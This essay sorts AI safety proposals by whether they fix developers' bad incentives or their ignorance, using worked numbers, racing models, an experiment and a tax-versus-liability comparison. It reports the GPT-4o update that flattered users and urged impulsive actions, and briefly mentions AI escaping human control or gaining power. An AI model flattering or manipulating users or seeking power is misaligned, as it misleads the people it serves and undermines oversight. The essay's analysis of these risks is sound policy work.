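# Bad incentives or ignorance: sorting AI safety proposals by the problem they fix

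## What does it mean to blame AI risk on bad incentives or on ignorance?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm because people misuse it, it malfunctions, or whole economies come to depend on it in damaging ways. The worst possibility is that AI systems escape human control and kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. A few companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable models. They decide how large a model to train, how long to test it and when to release it, so they largely determine how much of this risk everyone else faces.

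People who think AI developers take too much risk explain it in two ways. In the first, an incentive problem, a developer knows roughly what it is doing and goes ahead because it collects the gains while others bear most of the losses. In the second, an ignorance problem, the developer cares about the losses as much as anyone but goes ahead because it misjudges them. Taxes, legal liability and binding limits on development address bad incentives, while testing, forecasting and interpretability (research into the inner workings of models) address ignorance. A policy that fixes one problem may do nothing about the other.

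### The exchange of June 2024

*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) announced a guide for philanthropists from Founders Pledge, a non-profit that helps entrepreneurs give money away. The guide argues on economic grounds that AI companies stand to earn enormous profits while society bears the costs of their systems, as it does when a chemical company pollutes a river or a large bank fails. Competition makes this worse, according to the guide, because even a well-meaning company in a race has less and less to spend on addressing the harms it creates.

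Economists call such a cost an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a paper on markets for AI data, adds that these people never consented to it. Textbook examples are small, such as the bakery whose noise disturbs its neighbours in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who otherwise admires markets. A bakery that spends nothing on reducing noise can sell cheaper bread, and each customer buys the cheaper loaf because one purchase hardly changes the noise.

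Three days after Barnes's post, Matthew Barnett replied in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the announcement had appeared. He said he had read only a section of the guide's condensed version. He granted that AI has externalities, but said that any technology does and that some externalities are good. A disaster that threatened human existence would also threaten the developers, so it was unclear to him that a rational developer "informed of all relevant facts" would have any incentive to race dangerously. He thought the main danger was a "more fundamental knowledge problem" in which nobody can easily predict the long-term effects of wide AI use, so developers may act unwisely without being selfish. The answer to externalities might look like a tax on AI development, while the answer to the knowledge problem would look more like research into how AI is going to unfold, but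 nobody in the thread took up this point.

Barnett's first objection is weak, because pollution is also an ordinary externality and governments regulate it. The second is stronger, though others dispute it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written chiefly by Katja Grace, had already argued that knowing the danger need not remove the incentive, since most of the harm from extinction falls on other people. The valuable part of Barnett's comment is the distinction, which readers can keep even if they reject both objections.

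Later work also distinguishes bad incentives from ignorance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list gaps in scientific understanding separately from market failures in the *International AI Safety Report*. This scientific review was written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, market failures contribute to misaligned incentives "that persist even when evidence is available". Some current work still blames incentives alone. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), firms capture the private gains from frontier development but ignore the costs of catastrophic risk when deciding whether to release and scale up models.

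O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) give a different argument for starting with incentives in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*. They accept that experts are terrible at predicting technology. Ten years before the first reactor, Einstein saw no indication that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable, and soon afterwards the consensus had swung to fear of imminent nuclear holocaust. But they argue that one class of risk is "generally knowable in advance", the risks that arise because a company profits from using its technology in ways that society would not choose. They cite Amazon, where the sponsored products that shoppers clicked most were on average 17 percent more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33 percent lower by Amazon's own algorithms for quality, price and popularity. (Amazon disputes the conclusions and calls the data limited.) If the finding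 is right, Amazon had the information about which products were better. So O'Reilly and colleagues want regulators to spend less effort on predicting particular dangers and more on changing what companies get paid for.

### One inequality, three developers

A little algebra makes the disagreement sharper. Suppose a developer must decide whether to build a system that might cause a disaster. Let *b* be the developer's own gain from building and *c* its own loss if the disaster happens. Let *B* and *C* be the gain and the loss to society as a whole, developer included. Let *p* be the true probability of disaster, meaning the one that a fully informed observer would give, and *q* the probability that the developer believes. The developer builds if

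*b* > *q* × *c*

whereas society would want the system only if

*B* > *p* × *C*.

An incentive problem exists when *b* and *c* differ from *B* and *C* in a way that leads the developer to build what society would refuse, even if *q* equals *p*. An ignorance problem exists when *q* differs from *p* in a way that leads to the same result, even if the developer treats *B* and *C* as its own. Rivals can affect *b*, since part of the gain may come from arriving first.

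In a numerical example, society gains 20 from the system and the developer gains 10. In a disaster, society would lose 1,000 and the developer would lose 50. The true probability of disaster is 5 percent, so society's expected gain is 20 minus 50, or -30, and the system should not be built. The three developers below build it anyway.

| Developer | Expects now | Expects once it learns the true probability | Expects once it cares about everyone |
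|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Self-interested, believes 5 percent | 10 - 2.5 = 7.5, builds | 7.5, builds | -30, stops |
| (b) Public-spirited, believes 0.5 percent | 20 - 5 = 15, builds | -30, stops | 15, builds |
| (c) Self-interested, believes 0.5 percent | 10 - 0.25 = 9.75, builds | 7.5, builds | 15, builds |

Giving the developers correct information stops only developer (b). Developer (a) already has that information, and developer (c), on learning that the danger is ten times what it thought, becomes slightly less keen but still builds. Making the developers care about society's interests stops only (a). It makes (c) keener to build, because (c) now counts society's gain, which is larger than its own, while still underrating the danger. Stopping (c) takes both corrections.

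The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but 5 percent is not outlandish. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents estimated a more than 5 percent chance of catastrophe from each of the 24 risks they considered, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. Those estimates are for AI in general, while the example is about a single system.

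Developer (b) has real counterparts. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from disasters in other industries, describes a model for estimating patients' health needs. Its developers worried explicitly about racial bias, but they used healthcare spending as a stand-in for need, which hid the bias. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill they were. More concern would not obviously have helped these developers, who needed someone to show them that the stand-in was skewing the estimates.

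The example also shows that the incentive argument works only if the developer bears a smaller share of the loss than it takes of the gain. Society breaks even at a disaster probability of 2 percent (20 divided by 1,000). The self-interested developer breaks even at 20 percent (10 divided by 50), because it bears one twentieth of the loss but takes half of the gain. Below 2 percent, society wants the system and an informed developer builds it. Above 20 percent, even a selfish developer gives up if it knows the odds. Selfishness therefore causes harm only between the two thresholds. A developer that took one twentieth of both the gain and the loss, gaining 1 and risking 50, would break even at 2 percent and choose as society would, even though it bore only a small part of the loss.

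So the Founders Pledge guide's claim that outsiders bear most of the harm is not enough on its own, because it also matters who gets the benefits. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of firms that deploy AI at the risk of a security breach, makes the usual simplification of adding outsiders' losses but not their gains. The firm already counts its own expected loss from a breach, and society's expected loss is that amount multiplied by 1 + *e*, where *e* measures the harm to outsiders (19 in the example above). The model then yields the familiar result that society would never want more deployment than the firm chooses, and sometimes wants less. If outsiders also received a large enough share of the gains, society could want more deployment than the firm chooses.

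O'Reilly and colleagues face a similar limit. An observer can often tell in advance that a company's interests diverge from society's, and in which direction. But the divergence leads to a reckless decision only if the probability of disaster falls between the two thresholds, so somebody has to estimate that probability. This matters a great deal for a disaster that has never happened, but hardly at all for worse search results, because that harm is close to certain and everyone understands how it comes about.

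We can use the table to sort almost any proposal for making AI safer. A proposal addresses incentives if it would help even when developers knew everything, and it addresses ignorance if it would help even when they cared about everyone. A better test of whether a model can assist in a cyberattack addresses ignorance, because it is valuable to a developer that merely means well but useless to one that knows everything. A charge equal to the harm done to others addresses incentives, because it would affect a developer that knows everything and does not care. Some proposals address both. An enforced ban on the system in the example would stop all three developers, whatever they believed or wanted, though the government would have to know enough to ban the right thing.

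### Ignorance of the danger and ignorance of the remedy

Barnett's knowledge problem concerns the size of the danger. A developer can also know exactly how dangerous its system is and have no idea how to make it safer. Bengio and colleagues report both conditions. Developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, which is ignorance of the danger. They also cannot yet reliably train models to behave as intended, which is ignorance of the remedy. (Governments and outside researchers suffer from a further kind, since developers keep much of what they know to themselves. That is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to regulate them, but it leaves the developer's own belief *q* untouched.)

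Ignorance of the danger leads a well-meaning developer to risk disaster, while ignorance of the remedy leads it to forgo a good product. Suppose that a safeguard costing 3 could cut the probability of disaster from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. With the safeguard, the system is worth 20 - 3 - 5 = 12 to society. If nobody has discovered the safeguard, an informed and public-spirited developer rightly builds nothing, and society goes without the 12.

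The result is different for developer (a), the informed and selfish one. The safeguard would cut its own expected loss from 2.5 to 0.25, a saving of 2.25, but it costs 3, so the developer builds the dangerous version without it. If the safeguard cost 1, the developer would install it. Research into remedies can therefore influence a developer that warnings cannot, if the resulting remedy is cheap enough.

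*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) found all of these conditions at once in interviews with 35 people at IBM who build AI agents, which are systems that use software tools and carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. The interviews covered awareness of harms, motivation to act and ability to act, which roughly correspond to ignorance of the danger, incentives and ignorance of the remedy. Nine of the 35 described the field as too new for their organisations to have established practices or expertise, and one of them reported having "zero resources available". Twenty-two complained of the engineering effort that safeguards require, and ten said that safety work competed with business priorities. The developers lacked mature controls and often made the agent do less instead, for instance by restricting its tools or having a person approve its actions.

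Some developers in the study gave a risk higher priority because nobody understood how to mitigate it, so ignorance of the remedy does not always lead to neglect. The study covers one company, whose teams build products on top of general-purpose models, so its counts cannot show which problem matters most at a frontier developer. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that a single diagnosis will cover everyone.

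### Too much caution

Under the inequality, developers can err towards caution as well as recklessness. Suppose the true probability of disaster is 0.5 percent and a public-spirited developer believes it to be 5 percent. It expects -30, so it shelves a system worth 15 to society. Bad incentives can also make a developer too cautious. Suppose a developer keeps only 0.5 of the 20 that society gains, perhaps because competitors copy its work at once, but still stands to lose 50 in a disaster. At a true probability of 1.5 percent, society would come out 5 ahead, but the developer expects to lose 0.25 and declines. Barnett allowed for this by making the case for a tax depend on positive externalities not outweighing the negative ones. Anyone who infers from "developers have bad incentives" or "developers don't know what they are doing" that AI development is too fast therefore needs a further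 argument that the errors run towards recklessness.

### Causes that fit neither diagnosis

The inequality treats society's loss *C* as a given number. People who agree on every fact and wish everyone well may still disagree about that number, or about how to weigh it against a gain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who knows the odds and cares about all of society. How much extinction risk this planner accepts for faster economic growth depends heavily on risk aversion, the strength of the preference for a sure thing over a gamble. In some versions of the model, a planner with low risk aversion builds unless extinction is certain. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders discusses the first nuclear test, which some scientists had feared would ignite the atmosphere, and thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high.

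Others disagree about what counts as a loss. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, holds that "biological extinction, that's not the point", because intelligence and consciousness could carry on without human bodies. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio calls this "playing dice with humanity's future" and says he would like to criminalise attempts to build AI with its own self-interest that could overpower people. Their disagreement is moral and political, so neither a tax nor a test will resolve it. Better information would not change Sutton's mind. His view could be classed as an incentive problem because his valuation differs from society's, but he would deny that he cares too little about the future.

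The inequality also wrongly treats the company developing the AI as a single mind with a single belief. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) accordingly lists organisational risks separately from the pressures of an AI race. Fifteen of the 35 developers in the IBM interviews described limited responsibility for risks that arose in other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. "I'm the tech guy," said one, who regarded regulatory concerns as someone else's job.

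In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company's pre-release checks included no test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and has called the launch "the wrong call".

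This failure can be explained partly by ignorance, since OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and partly by something like an incentive, since the company deferred to what users enjoyed. But its testers already had part of the necessary knowledge, and they were overruled. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good, which gives more weight to the kind of doubts its testers had raised.

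## Would a developer who knew the danger still build the system?

Barnett doubted that informed developers would race, because an AI system that killed everybody would kill them too. A factory owner who poisons a river, by contrast, can avoid the harm by living upstream.

### The case that shared danger is enough

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) describes the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the smartest people in nearly every field, as a coordination problem. Everyone might privately think it mad to rush, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Barnett disagreed at length in a comment beneath the essay. He argued that the main benefits would be shared as well as the danger, since higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs would reach nearly everyone, whichever company built AGI first. A catastrophe would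 also wipe out the billions of dollars in equity that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hold. In his view, the companies only look as if they are racing, and the explanation is "epistemic, not game-theoretic": they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much economic growth matters.

This argument holds even if developers bear only part of the loss. In the previous section, a developer that took one twentieth of both the gain and the loss chose exactly as society would. An engineer's own death is a minuscule part of the death of humanity, but so is the engineer's share of the benefit from a cure for cancer. If the two shares are about equal, the engineer has the right incentives and only needs to know about the danger.

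Katja Grace, who wrote most of the AI Impacts page on extinction risk, has given a different reason to doubt that racing benefits the racers. In an ordinary arms race, a country that arms faster than its enemy can win. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace's 2023 essay for Time, pointed out that the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI, in which case the company that finishes first gains nothing. She compared the developers to people on thin ice who could all reach what they want by stepping carefully. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she again argued that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". Anyone who races anyway may be making a mistake that better information could correct.

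But the person on Grace's ice who considers sprinting is not obviously ignorant. He knows the ice may break and drown them all. He is tempted because he thinks Bob might sprint, and he trusts his own footing more than Bob's. That trust may be misplaced, but his worry about Bob may be accurate.

Barnett's argument doesn't handle Bob's case well. It relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs faster growth against a higher chance of extinction and stops when the extra risk is no longer worth it. The model has only one decision-maker, so it has no coordination problem. It can help us work out how fast a sensible planner would go, but not whether competing companies would go at the same speed.

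Later in the discussion, Barnett conceded that a small lead over a competitor can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, and that companies may accept a little more existential risk to get it. He still doubted that this effect was large enough to make the best pace for society meaningfully slower than the actual one. The remaining question is how large the effect is, and neither side can settle it by pointing out that everybody would die.

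### Why an informed person might go ahead

AI Impacts had already described two people who know the danger, care about it and go ahead anyway. One needs a lawyer and can hire a human for $10,000 or an AI for $100. This customer believes that AI systems like the cheap lawyer have bad motives and are gradually taking resources and power from humanity. But a single purchase contributes very little to that, so the customer hires the AI and saves $9,900.

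The other person is deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call the project off. This person thinks models will become an existential threat at some scale and gives this one a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Calling the project off would badly damage the person's career. The person values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as that career. A 1 percent chance of losing that future is therefore an expected loss of less than a tenth of a career. That is smaller than the damage from calling the project off, so the person deploys the model.

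The lawyer example is like the noisy bakery, with a customer who does a tiny amount of harm. The model example is a better answer to Barnett, because one decision could kill people, including the person who makes it. The example works because the probability is small. If calling off the project cost the whole career, the same person would still call it off at any probability above 10 percent. Shared danger does restrain people, but it may do so only at a level of risk that most of humanity would find appalling. Small risks also add up. If 69 models in a row each carried an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them safely would be about one half.

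Barnett's argument also assumes that the developers will still be alive when the harm occurs. An executive who expects the catastrophe in fifty years may not expect to live that long. AI Impacts notes that the harm may take decades to arrive, that people commonly care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now, and that many claim not to care intrinsically whether humanity survives in the long run.

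A developer who knew the danger might still build the system, because refusing saves nobody if somebody else will build it anyway. Elon Musk gave this reason for entering the race despite his own warnings. He said in June 2025 that "it's happening whether I do it or not", so he would rather be a participant than a spectator (quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* applies the same reasoning to employees, arguing that a researcher who quits reduces the danger only to the extent that the replacement is less skilled. One reader objected that this cannot excuse a chief executive, who controls how the company spends its money. The objection is fair, but a chief executive still has to consider the other companies.

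The selfish, informed developer in the earlier example gains 10 from building and loses 50 in a disaster. Alone, it won't build if the probability of disaster exceeds 20 percent. Adding an identical rival shows how much rivals matter. Each developer gains 10 if it builds, whatever the other does, and loses 50 in a disaster, whoever causes it.

| Chance of disaster if one builds | Chance if both build | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back | Outcome |
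|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 25 percent | Build: -2.5; hold back: -7.5 | Build: 2.5; hold back: 0 | Both build |
| 21 percent | 25 percent | Build: -2.5; hold back: -10.5 | Build: -0.5; hold back: 0 | Both build, or neither does |
| 21 percent | 45 percent | Build: -12.5; hold back: -10.5 | Build: -0.5; hold back: 0 | Neither builds |

When the risk is 15 percent if one developer builds and 25 percent if both do, each does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Both end up with -2.5, although they would get 0 if neither built. Both know the odds and share the danger, and neither gets a prize for being first. A lone developer facing a 25 percent risk would stop, but when a rival is building, stopping removes only 10 points of the risk and still gives up the whole gain.

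If the chance of disaster is 21 percent with one system and 25 percent with two, each developer builds only if it expects the other to build, so a credible promise not to build could save them both. If the chances are 21 and 45 percent, a second system adds so much danger that a developer holds back even if its rival builds, and Barnett is right in that case.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found something similar in a fuller model of competing firms. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, firms in their model may keep racing because others are, even when the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative.

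### Two firms and a safety threshold

Real developers choose whether to build and how fast, and they can respond to each other along the way. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this choice in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) to find out when profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

The model has two firms. Each chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (as fast as it can go) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents something like the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed.

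There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time. The hazard stays the same or increases as the gap between that firm's capability and the threshold widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold does not immediately make anyone safe, because the dangerous system still exists and the firms have to wait for safety to catch up.

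Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Its own capability has the larger effect, so both earn more when both advance. The firms can race, going at full speed forever, or pace, moving along the threshold together without risk. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, pairs of plans that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own.

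Let *g* be the speed of the threshold, *α* the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's. Two firms that race together have profits that grow faster than if they paced together, by

(1 - *g*) × (*α* - *β*).

If the hazard is below this amount, the extra growth outweighs the danger. Of pacing and racing, only racing can last, because either firm can stop pacing and do at least as well as if both had raced.

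A firm that slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing sacrifices more growth, because the rival does not slow down in return. It gives up

(1 - *g*) × *α*.

If the hazard exceeds this larger amount, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. Permanent racing stops being an equilibrium and pacing remains. Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria. (Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh compare these amounts with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.)

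In one of their examples *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle region. Their formulas give a value of 0.40 times a firm's initial profit rate for pacing and about 0.345 times for racing, so both firms would prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until the other catches up, and then finds that the other won't slow down, it gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though racing leaves each worth about 14 percent less than pacing would.

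The example doesn't specify the unit of time for these hazards. If the unit were 30 years, the firms would discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and racing would be the only equilibrium at any hazard below about 1.7 percent a year. Two fully informed firms would therefore race at a steady hazard of 1.5 percent a year, even though it implies a 36 percent chance of disaster within 30 years.

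The firms in the model know the hazard. Suppose instead that both believe it is 0.4, with the cutoffs still at 0.5 and 1, so they race. If the true hazard is 1.2, they are racing only because they are mistaken, and Barnett's diagnosis would be correct. Telling them the truth would make permanent racing unsustainable. If the true hazard is 0.8, telling them makes pacing possible, but each firm also has to expect the other to pace. If it is 0.45, they would keep racing even after learning the truth.

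Information can also come too late. When the leading firm is already far above the threshold, pausing means a long wait during which it forgoes profits and the danger remains. The leader may prefer to keep racing at a hazard level where it would have chosen to pace if it had started at the threshold.

Safety research, however, can change the behaviour of firms that don't respond to warnings. If the threshold rises at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms now give up little growth by pacing. A constant hazard of 0.45, which previously led to racing, is then high enough to rule out permanent racing. The faster-rising threshold changes firms' incentives in the same way as a cheaper safeguard.

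Barnett could fairly object that firms in this model lose only their profits, whereas people who run real companies would also lose their lives and their families. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would find it easier to pace if they counted any of the wider losses. The cutoffs for real developers may therefore be lower, but they would be zero only if developers refused any risk of disaster, whatever the gain. The model also assumes that each firm can see what its rival is doing, and hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

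### How much of the race comes from wanting to lead?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate the size of the different pressures. The model follows three developers from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A slower developer has more safety knowledge when it reaches each new level of capability, but it is exposed for longer to the dangers of the models it already has.

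A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its odds. At the strength of competition Gan sets, a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, up from a third without the lead.

Gan then asks how large a reduction in hazard would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. In the main scenario the answer is 8.3 percent a month, which Gan divides into three parts:

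- Discounting contributes 0.25, because developers prefer to have their profits sooner.
- The hazard externality contributes 0.5. A developer's extra speed endangers the stakes of all three companies, and it counts only its own.
- The contest for the lead contributes 7.5, because a developer that delays hands better odds to its rivals.

If one limit on pace binds every developer, none of them loses ground by slowing down. If that limit were set to maximise their combined profits, a 0.25 percent reduction in the chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify a month's delay. Racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while developers under the common limit take 69 months with a 6 percent chance. This limit is based only on the three companies' profits, not on consumers' gains or everyone else's losses, so even selfish companies would choose to go almost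 four times more slowly if they could bind one another.

The share of the difference that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest while keeping the externality lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance from 75 to 33 percent, which leaves only 39 percent of the gap to attribute to the contest.

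| Contest's share of the gap in catastrophe probability | 75 percent chance at full speed | 25 percent chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the contest first | 91 percent | 69 percent |
| Remove the externality first | 39 percent | 20 percent |
| Average of the two orders | 65 percent | 44 percent |

The order matters because the two pressures multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates in effect triples the weight of every private reward for speed, including the prize. Removing either pressure therefore removes much of the racing. Quoting the 91 percent alone would be a mistake. At the lower level of danger, the externality explains more of the racing than the contest does, on average.

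None of these numbers is an estimate of how real companies behave. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, and Gan assumed others, such as the size of the prize. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. Discounting and the externality could not explain that much, so Gan set the strength of the contest to account for the rest.

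That last step matters for choosing between the two diagnoses, because ignorance could explain the rest just as well. The developers in Gan's model know the danger. By Gan's formulas, developers who believed the chance of catastrophe at full speed was about 12 percent, when it was really 75 percent, would spend the same half of their computing power on research even without competition. Someone who saw only the speed of the race could not tell these mistaken developers from Gan's informed, competing ones.

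Gan's results also contain the best support for Barnett. In the version without a contest, the developers are still selfish and ignore the danger to one another, yet they take 55 months. Shared danger slows them down a great deal when nobody gains by leading. So Barnett's argument depends much more on his other premise, that the benefits do not go mainly to whoever finishes first, than on the fact that everyone would die. That premise is plausible for medical breakthroughs but, as he half conceded, much less plausible for market share, which can decide whether a company survives.

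In the model, one developer can also reduce the danger by slowing down alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That 18-point reduction still matters, though it is only 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. The developer declines to slow down because it would give up its chance of the prize, which is a different excuse from saying that its restraint would make no difference.

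### People who could see the odds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they know the risks and face a rival, which models of rational firms cannot show. They recruited 471 paid volunteers online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that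 player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Both players could see the accumulated risks on the screen.

The pay-offs might tempt even a cautious person to take slightly more risk than the other player. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against an opponent who never does, wins outright with only a 10 percent risk of a setback and can expect about 99.

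Players chose Unsafe often in all three groups, even at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They had also expected people's general taste for risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices, and it did not. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe did roughly double after an opponent had chosen it, although this effect fell just short of statistical significance in the preregistered version of the analysis.

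The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one regression, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter when both players had just played Safe, which fits the idea that people take risks when they fall behind. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the regression left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish causes. It seems safer to conclude that people match a reckless rival than that falling behind makes them reckless.

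In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players therefore had more reason to be careful than a developer whose mistakes fall mostly on others, and they were still not careful. But losing a few units of experimental money is a poor substitute for losing one's life, and the experiment cannot show how people would treat a danger they shared.

This is also hard to apply to real developers, because the players read the odds off a screen, whereas a company leader who announces a probability of catastrophe may not believe it the way people believe in everyday dangers like traffic. *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that the reasoning about rivals contains some truth but explains too much. It puts more weight on optimism and on a culture that has got used to extreme risks. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure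 over fifty years, while some AI executives calmly discuss chances of catastrophe above 10 percent. If those executives do not really believe their own numbers, they are less informed than they sound, and Barnett's diagnosis applies to them after all.

Still, his more general claim, that fully informed developers would have no clear incentive to race dangerously, is too strong. A selfish developer shares the danger, so it has a reason to stop, and that reason grows with the danger. But it would compare the danger it could remove by holding back with everything it would lose, and the presence of rivals means it would remove less danger and lose more. Correct information would stop such a developer if the danger were great enough, or if it could also count on its rivals to slow down. If the danger were moderate and a valuable lead were at stake, a developer that understood and feared the risk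 could still build the system.

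## Which proposals work by changing developers' incentives?

A selfish developer that understands the danger may still build, so stopping it means changing what it stands to gain or lose. A tax on building reduces the gain, *b*. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, increases the loss, *c*. Either can stop a developer that knows how likely a disaster is. Liability has less effect on a developer that underestimates the danger, because that developer also underestimates its chance of having to pay damages, whereas it knows it will have to pay a tax.

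In the earlier example, the developer gains 10, but a disaster would cost society 1,000, of which the developer would bear 50. Developer (a) knows that the probability of disaster is 5 percent, while (b) and (c) believe it is 0.5 percent. Full liability would make the developer pay for the other 950 as well.

| Policy | (a) Selfish, informed | (b) Public-spirited, mistaken | (c) Selfish, mistaken |
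|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5, builds | 15, builds | 9.75, builds |
| Full liability | 10 - 50 = -40, stops | 15, builds | 10 - 5 = 5, builds |
| Tax of 10 | 7.5 - 10 = -2.5, stops | 15, builds | 9.75 - 10 = -0.25, stops |
| Full liability and correct information | -40, stops | -30, stops | -40, stops |

Liability stops (a) but leaves (c) expecting a profit of 5. Correct information alone doesn't stop (c) either, but the two together do. The tax stops both selfish developers. Anything above 9.75 would be enough, and a tax above 10 would stop even a selfish developer that thought disaster was impossible. Neither policy need move (b), which regards taxes and damages as transfers from one part of society to another. (A tax too large for it to pay would stop it, and a very high one might make it wonder what the government knew.)

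The tax's advantage over liability depends on the government estimating the risk correctly. A corrective tax equals the expected harm to other people, which is 5 percent of 950, or 47.5. A government that shared (c)'s mistaken belief would charge 4.75, and both selfish developers would pay it and build. Under liability, the government only has to add up the damage afterwards. If only (a) knows how dangerous its system is, liability will still stop it, but a tax probably won't.

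Liability also gives developers a better reason to install safeguards. The safeguard described earlier costs 3 and cuts the probability of disaster by nine tenths. Under full liability, it saves (a) an expected 45, so (a) installs it and builds the safer system, as society wants. Even (c) would install it, because its expected saving of 4.5 exceeds the cost. A flat tax gives neither developer a reason to install the safeguard, because the tax is the same either way. A tax of 10 also blocks the safer system along with the dangerous one. The government could offer a lower rate to developers that install the safeguard, but then officials would need to know which safeguards work.

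Both instruments can also charge too much. Half of the gain in the example goes to outsiders, but a developer that pays for all the harm isn't compensated for that half. It abandons the system once the probability of disaster passes 1 percent, although the system would benefit society on balance up to 2 percent. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could bring the dynamism of the American software industry "to a dramatic halt", and that worry is justified when the probability is between 1 and 2 percent. A tax-setter could fix this by subtracting the outsiders' gain, which lowers the correct charge from 47.5 to 37.5, but courts have no obvious way to do the same.

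### Taxing what a government can measure

Governments can't measure the probability of disaster, so lawmakers tax other things. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Neither tax would do much to prevent a catastrophe. A developer can cut its electricity use with more efficient chips and still train the same dangerous model, and a one-time tax on a company's existing value hardly affects whether the next model is worth building.

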